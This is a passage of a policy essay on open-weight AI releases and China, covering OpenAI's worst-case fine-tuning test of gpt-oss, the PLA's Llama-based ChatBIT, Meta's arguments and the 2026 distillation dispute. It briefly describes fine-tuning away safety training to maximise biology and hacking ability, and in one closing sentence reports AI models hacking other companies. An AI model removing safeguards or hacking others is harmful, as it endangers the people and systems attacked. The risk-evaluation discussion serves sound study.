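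Before releasing its open-weight gpt-oss models in August 2025, OpenAI assumed that attackers would get past the safeguards and tried to measure the result. For *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs*, Wallace, Watkins and colleagues (2025) trained gpt-oss to be as capable as possible in biology and hacking. They gave the biology version a web browser and trained the hacking version on security puzzles. Both did worse than o3, a closed model that OpenAI had rated below its "High" danger level in the two fields. Gpt-oss might have slightly increased the biology capabilities available from open models, but it did not advance them substantially.

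OpenAI ran this test on its own model, and an attacker with better data or more time might get stronger results. But the test was close to the one SB 1047 would have required, and it shows that a developer can run such a test before release. The protection Muse Spark Open gets from its extra safety training depends on how well that training survives fine-tuning, and on what the model can do if it doesn't.

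## Does releasing weights help China?

A foreign army can remove a model's safety training as easily as a fraudster can, but critics who worry about China also object to handing over the model itself. Training a leading model takes costly research and thousands of advanced chips. In its 2024 comment to the NTIA, Meta cited estimates that training a next-generation language model would cost more than $1 billion within a few years. The United States limits China's access to the best AI chips to make such training harder there. But running a downloaded model takes far less hardware than training it did. These critics therefore argue that publishing the weights gives China the benefit of chips that the United States restricts it from buying.

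### The Chinese military's use of Llama

In November 2024 Reuters reported that researchers linked to the People's Liberation Army (PLA) had built a military tool on Llama. Six researchers from three institutions had described it in a paper that June, according to The Japan Times's version of the story (2024). Two of the institutions belonged to the Academy of Military Science, the PLA's leading research body. The researchers had adapted a version of Llama 2 with 13 billion weights into ChatBIT, a chatbot for processing intelligence and informing operational decisions. Nover reports in *Meta’s AI is being used by Chinese military researchers* that the researchers also expected it to help with strategic planning and simulation training.

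Meta's terms prohibited military use. The company told Reuters that the researchers had broken those terms and that it had taken unspecified action against them. It also called the alleged role of a "single, and outdated, version" of an American model irrelevant, saying that China was investing more than a trillion dollars to overtake the United States in AI. When a former Meta executive later cited the Reuters report to American lawmakers, Meta disputed its accuracy, according to eWeek.

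Meta was probably right that ChatBIT mattered little. Meyer (2024), in *Meta's military push is as much about the battle for open-source AI*, pointed out that it wasn't clear whether anybody was using the tool. Reuters had reported that ChatBIT beat some models that were "roughly 90% as capable" as OpenAI's GPT-4, but Meyer said it was unclear what "capable" meant. Still, the episode showed that Meta's ban on military use is hard to enforce once a model is released, as RSIS (2025), a school of international studies in Singapore, observed.

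The Foundation for American Innovation, a Washington think tank, agreed with Meta about ChatBIT but still opposed the company's open-weight policy. It judged the 13-billion-weight model "not particularly powerful" and thought Chinese developers could probably come close to Meta's best model without help. It was worried about Meta's commitment to publishing ever stronger models. It warned that if Meta released one with powerful military, cyber or biological uses, China could catch up with the state of the art overnight. It expected the danger to grow because American chip controls would widen the gap between the two countries' best models.

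Michael McCaul, the Republican chair of the House Foreign Affairs Committee, cited ChatBIT as a reason to pass the ENFORCE Act, which would authorise export controls on AI models. Meta was lobbying against the bill. The Foundation for American Innovation took the lobbying as a tacit admission that Meta intended to release dangerous models, but a company might also oppose the bill because it distrusted how officials would use that power.

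### Standards, theft and security

Meta and its executives have given three main reasons for publishing weights even though China can download them. Sherman has given none of them in his known public statements. The passages of his SB 1047 letter that the Washington Examiner quoted do not mention China. The closest he came was a 2025 talk that its organiser, the North Capital Forum, said would cover how open models help build "global standards for responsible and ethical AI".

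Meta made the argument about standards in its comment to the NTIA. It said developers around the world would build on whatever open models were available, so restricting American models would let other countries' models take their place, and those might not reflect American values. Meta compared such restrictions to the old export controls on encryption in web browsers, which the government largely abandoned after they proved counterproductive. The comparison is a useful warning about controlling something foreigners can make for themselves, but it fits AI less well as long as training a leading model depends on chips that the United States and its allies can withhold.

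The argument also implies a tradeoff, because an American model is most likely to become the world's standard if it is the best available, and that is also the model a rival would most want. Releasing a weaker model would give rivals less, but it would also attract fewer users.

Zuckerberg made the argument about theft in July 2024, in an essay that accompanied new Llama models. According to Time, he wrote that China was good at espionage and that most technology companies' security was far too weak to stop it from stealing their weights. He argued that closing the models would therefore leave a few large companies and America's adversaries with the best AI, while startups and universities went without. Andrea Miotti of Control AI, an AI safety campaign group, replied that Zuckerberg's solution to theft was "to just give it to them for free".

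Zuckerberg's argument applies more strongly to a state than to ordinary criminals, because a government with capable spies needs to steal only one copy. But a theft can fail or take months, and Zuckerberg later wrote in his August 2026 essay, published by Meta, that keeping "even a two-month advantage is incredibly valuable".

Zuckerberg argued in 2024 that large actors such as governments would have the computing power to keep attackers in check. Hamza Tariq Chaudhry of the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit concerned with AI risk, answered that "not all 'large actors' are benevolent" and that authoritarian states would probably use models like Llama to hold on to power. Zuckerberg's argument is much more reassuring about small groups than about China, which has a great deal of computing power of its own.

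Clegg made the security argument in *Open Source AI Can Help America Lead in AI*, a November 2024 post. He announced that Meta was making Llama available to American defence agencies and their contractors. One contractor, Scale AI, was fine-tuning it to help plan operations and identify adversaries' vulnerabilities. Clegg expected a global standard for open models to emerge, as had happened with Linux and Android, whether or not the United States took part. He thought the standard would become embedded in infrastructure and finance, so wide use of American models would serve the country's security as well as its economy.

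The post appeared only days after the ChatBIT report, though Meyer doubted that Meta could have assembled so many partners in that time. The defence work is weak support for open release in any case, because Meta could have given the weights to American agencies privately. Clegg's argument about a global standard does require publishing the weights, but it may overstate how much influence a standard brings. The organisers of Sherman's talk presented open models as a way for countries to keep control of their own technology. The more control a country has over its copy, the less leverage the United States gets from having supplied it. The United States would still have a subtler influence, through the choices the developer made in training and the tools that foreign programmers get used to.

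### Stoica's prediction

In August 2024, Ion Stoica, a Berkeley professor and co-founder of the AI company Databricks, told The Markup that if SB 1047 passed, foreign open models, probably Chinese, would overtake American ones within a year. Three of the top six were already Chinese, according to Chatbot Arena, an evaluation method he had helped devise. His prediction offers a partial test of the argument about standards.

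Newsom vetoed the bill that September, and Chinese models overtook American ones in downloads anyway. According to The Decoder's report on a Stanford analysis, Alibaba's Qwen replaced Llama in September 2025 as the most downloaded family of language models on Hugging Face. Over the year to August 2025, Chinese developers had 17.1 per cent of downloads and American developers 15.8 per cent. In a spring review, Hugging Face (2026) put the Chinese share over the past year at 41 per cent.

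A small, convenient model can be downloaded more often than a better one. But by August 2026 Chinese companies also led on performance, with Moonshot's Kimi K3, Alibaba's Qwen3.8-Max and DeepSeek's V4-Flash, according to BNN Bloomberg's *Meta launches new AI model as Zuckerberg champions open-weight push* (2026). American businesses were becoming more willing to use Chinese models, according to *Chinese open source AI is starting to win over U.S. businesses* (Nolan, 2026). In its claim for Muse Spark Open that October, even Meta compared the model only with other American open-weight models.

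None of this proves Stoica wrong, because he predicted what would happen if SB 1047 became law, and it didn't. If it had, the Chinese lead might have come sooner or been larger. But the lead appeared without the bill, so opponents can't use it as evidence of what the bill would have done.

The record better supports Meta's argument about standards. Other countries did fill the gap when the best American models were unavailable for download. But that gap existed because American companies, for a time including Meta, had chosen to keep their best models closed, not because any law required it. Leaving companies free to publish wasn't enough, so a government that wanted an American standard would have had to persuade them to do it.

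### Did Chinese developers build on Llama?

Many Chinese companies built on American AI systems at first. In 2023 the Chinese startup 01.AI presented its model as an alternative to Llama, but some of the model's technology came from Llama, according to OODA Loop's *China's Rush to Dominate A.I. Comes With a Twist*, a summary of a New York Times report. The Times described Chinese companies as relying almost entirely on underlying American systems.

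EleutherAI, a non-profit AI research group, disputed how much 01.AI had gained from Llama 2. The startup's model, Yi-34B, used Llama 2's architecture, the arrangement of calculations that a model performs. The differences between that architecture and the original 2017 design were already public, and Meta had not invented them. EleutherAI said that training data was the main reason language models differ, that Meta had disclosed nothing useful about its own, and that 01.AI had developed its own English and Chinese dataset. Copying an architecture saves a developer some design work and makes its model compatible with other people's software, but it doesn't provide the results of expensive training, as the weights do. The ChatBIT researchers, by contrast, started from a model that Meta had already trained.

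Stanford HAI's *Beyond DeepSeek* gives a similar history for the wider industry. Many Chinese laboratories first built on Llama and its architecture, but China's best models did not depend on American-trained ones for long. Just over two years after ChatGPT appeared, DeepSeek released R1, a reasoning model whose ability and efficiency shocked investors. Llama made it easier for some Chinese developers to start, though it is hard to say how much time it saved them. That help does not explain why they led three years later, when Meta's own models had fallen behind.

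The Foundation for American Innovation's forecast that the gap between the two countries' best models would widen has not held up well either, since Kimi K3 narrowed it. But the forecast was conditional on better enforcement of the chip controls, and Amodei still described chip smuggling as "rampant" in 2026. The smaller gap helps Meta's case, since a Chinese developer with a strong model of its own gains less from an American one.

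### The dispute of 2026

Kimi K3's debut alarmed people in Washington as well as Silicon Valley. Axios reported that the Trump administration considered sanctions against Chinese laboratories accused of stealing American research through distillation. Some officials were reportedly also considering a ban on American companies using Chinese open-weight models.

The technology industry responded on 24 July with an open letter, Microsoft's *Open Weights and American AI Leadership* (2026). About 25 companies signed at first, including Nvidia, Microsoft and Meta, according to Park's *25 Tech Giants Defend Open-Weight AI* (2026). By 2 August, 235 had signed, according to Willison's *Open letters about AI development* (2026). Google and OpenAI joined within days, leaving Anthropic as the only leading AI developer to decline, according to Axios' *Anthropic's lonely island* (2026).

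The signatories conceded that developers cannot control weights after release and that modified copies are hard to trace. Much as Meta had in 2024, they still warned against "premature restrictions" that would drive innovation overseas. They never mentioned China, although the restrictions under discussion were aimed at Chinese models. Several signatories would profit from open models wherever they were made, since Nvidia sells the chips and Microsoft rents out the computers that run them.

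They also defended distillation as a widely used technique and asked officials not to confuse it with misappropriation. They wanted "targeted legal and commercial frameworks" for unlawful copying from closed models. Amodei agreed with that in his reply, published by Anthropic, but he put much more weight on the danger. He argued that because distillation takes far less computing power than training from scratch, it lets Chinese developers partly evade the chip controls and come within a few months of the best American models. He wanted the government to crack down on industrial-scale distillation. Anthropic had accused DeepSeek of the practice. Axios noted that critics found the accusation awkward because Anthropic had paid $1.5 billion to settle a copyright lawsuit over pirated books.

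Distillation complicates the case against open weights because it can transfer much of a closed model's ability without access to its weights. But a closed model's developer can at least watch for distillation, while someone who has downloaded a model's weights can generate as much training data as their hardware allows.

On China, Amodei considered open release a secondary question. His main fear was that an authoritarian government would build more powerful AI than the United States and use it for military superiority or repression. He wrote that the most dangerous model might be one trained in secret and given only to the PLA and the security services. Banning American businesses from using Chinese open models would do nothing to prevent that. He wanted to deny China powerful chips and the equipment to make them.

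Zuckerberg agreed with him on both points. He told the Financial Times in July that a ban on Chinese models would not be effective (Constantin, 2026, *Mark Zuckerberg says the US should not block Chinese AI models*). He wrote in his August essay that export controls on chips had slowed foreign laboratories and should continue. He said the United States should compete by building data centres and power plants faster and easing the restrictions on training data that he thought put American open models at a disadvantage. He believed any policy that delayed American releases, "even by a month", could put the country's lead at risk.

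Zuckerberg did not explain how support for chip controls fits with publishing weights. If a two-month lead is so valuable, a company that published its best model immediately would give up that lead. The two policies are easier to reconcile if developers publish only models that have been on the market for a while or that Chinese models already match. Meta came close to this when it released Muse Spark 1.2's weights two months after promising them. Chip controls also still have some effect after publication, because a country needs large numbers of chips to run a model for millions of users.

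Zuckerberg's position on distillation is harder to defend as a policy on China. He wrote that "you can learn from anything you can observe" and that the United States could not lead if it restricted itself. The same principle would entitle Chinese companies to learn from American closed models, and unlike the July signatories, he did not rule out unlawful extraction. Meta had distilled Muse Glimmer from its own model, which raises no such problem. But Nolan reported that Meta's recent models had fallen short of OpenAI's and Anthropic's, and a company that is behind stands to gain most from being allowed to learn from its rivals.

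Other critics were more concerned with Meta's motives and the pace of development. Matt Lane of Fight for the Future, a digital rights group, agreed with Zuckerberg that open-source AI is important but said that only Meta would benefit if everyone used Meta's systems (Chan and Ortutay, 2026, *Mark Zuckerberg writes 6,500-word essay calling concentration the biggest AI risk*). He wanted as much competition as possible. That is a problem for Meta's argument about standards, because there might be no American standard if the world builds on many companies' open models.

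Anthony Aguirre, who heads the Future of Life Institute, pointed to recent incidents in which AI models, including one of Meta's, had hacked other companies. He called on governments to help pause advanced AI development. Zuckerberg's warning about delays applies much less to a pause that China joins than to one that only American companies observe. Amodei, who was asking for mandatory safety tests, accepted that they would have to be global to work. He thought Beijing might cooperate at least on preventing biological weapons made with AI, because an epidemic would threaten China too.
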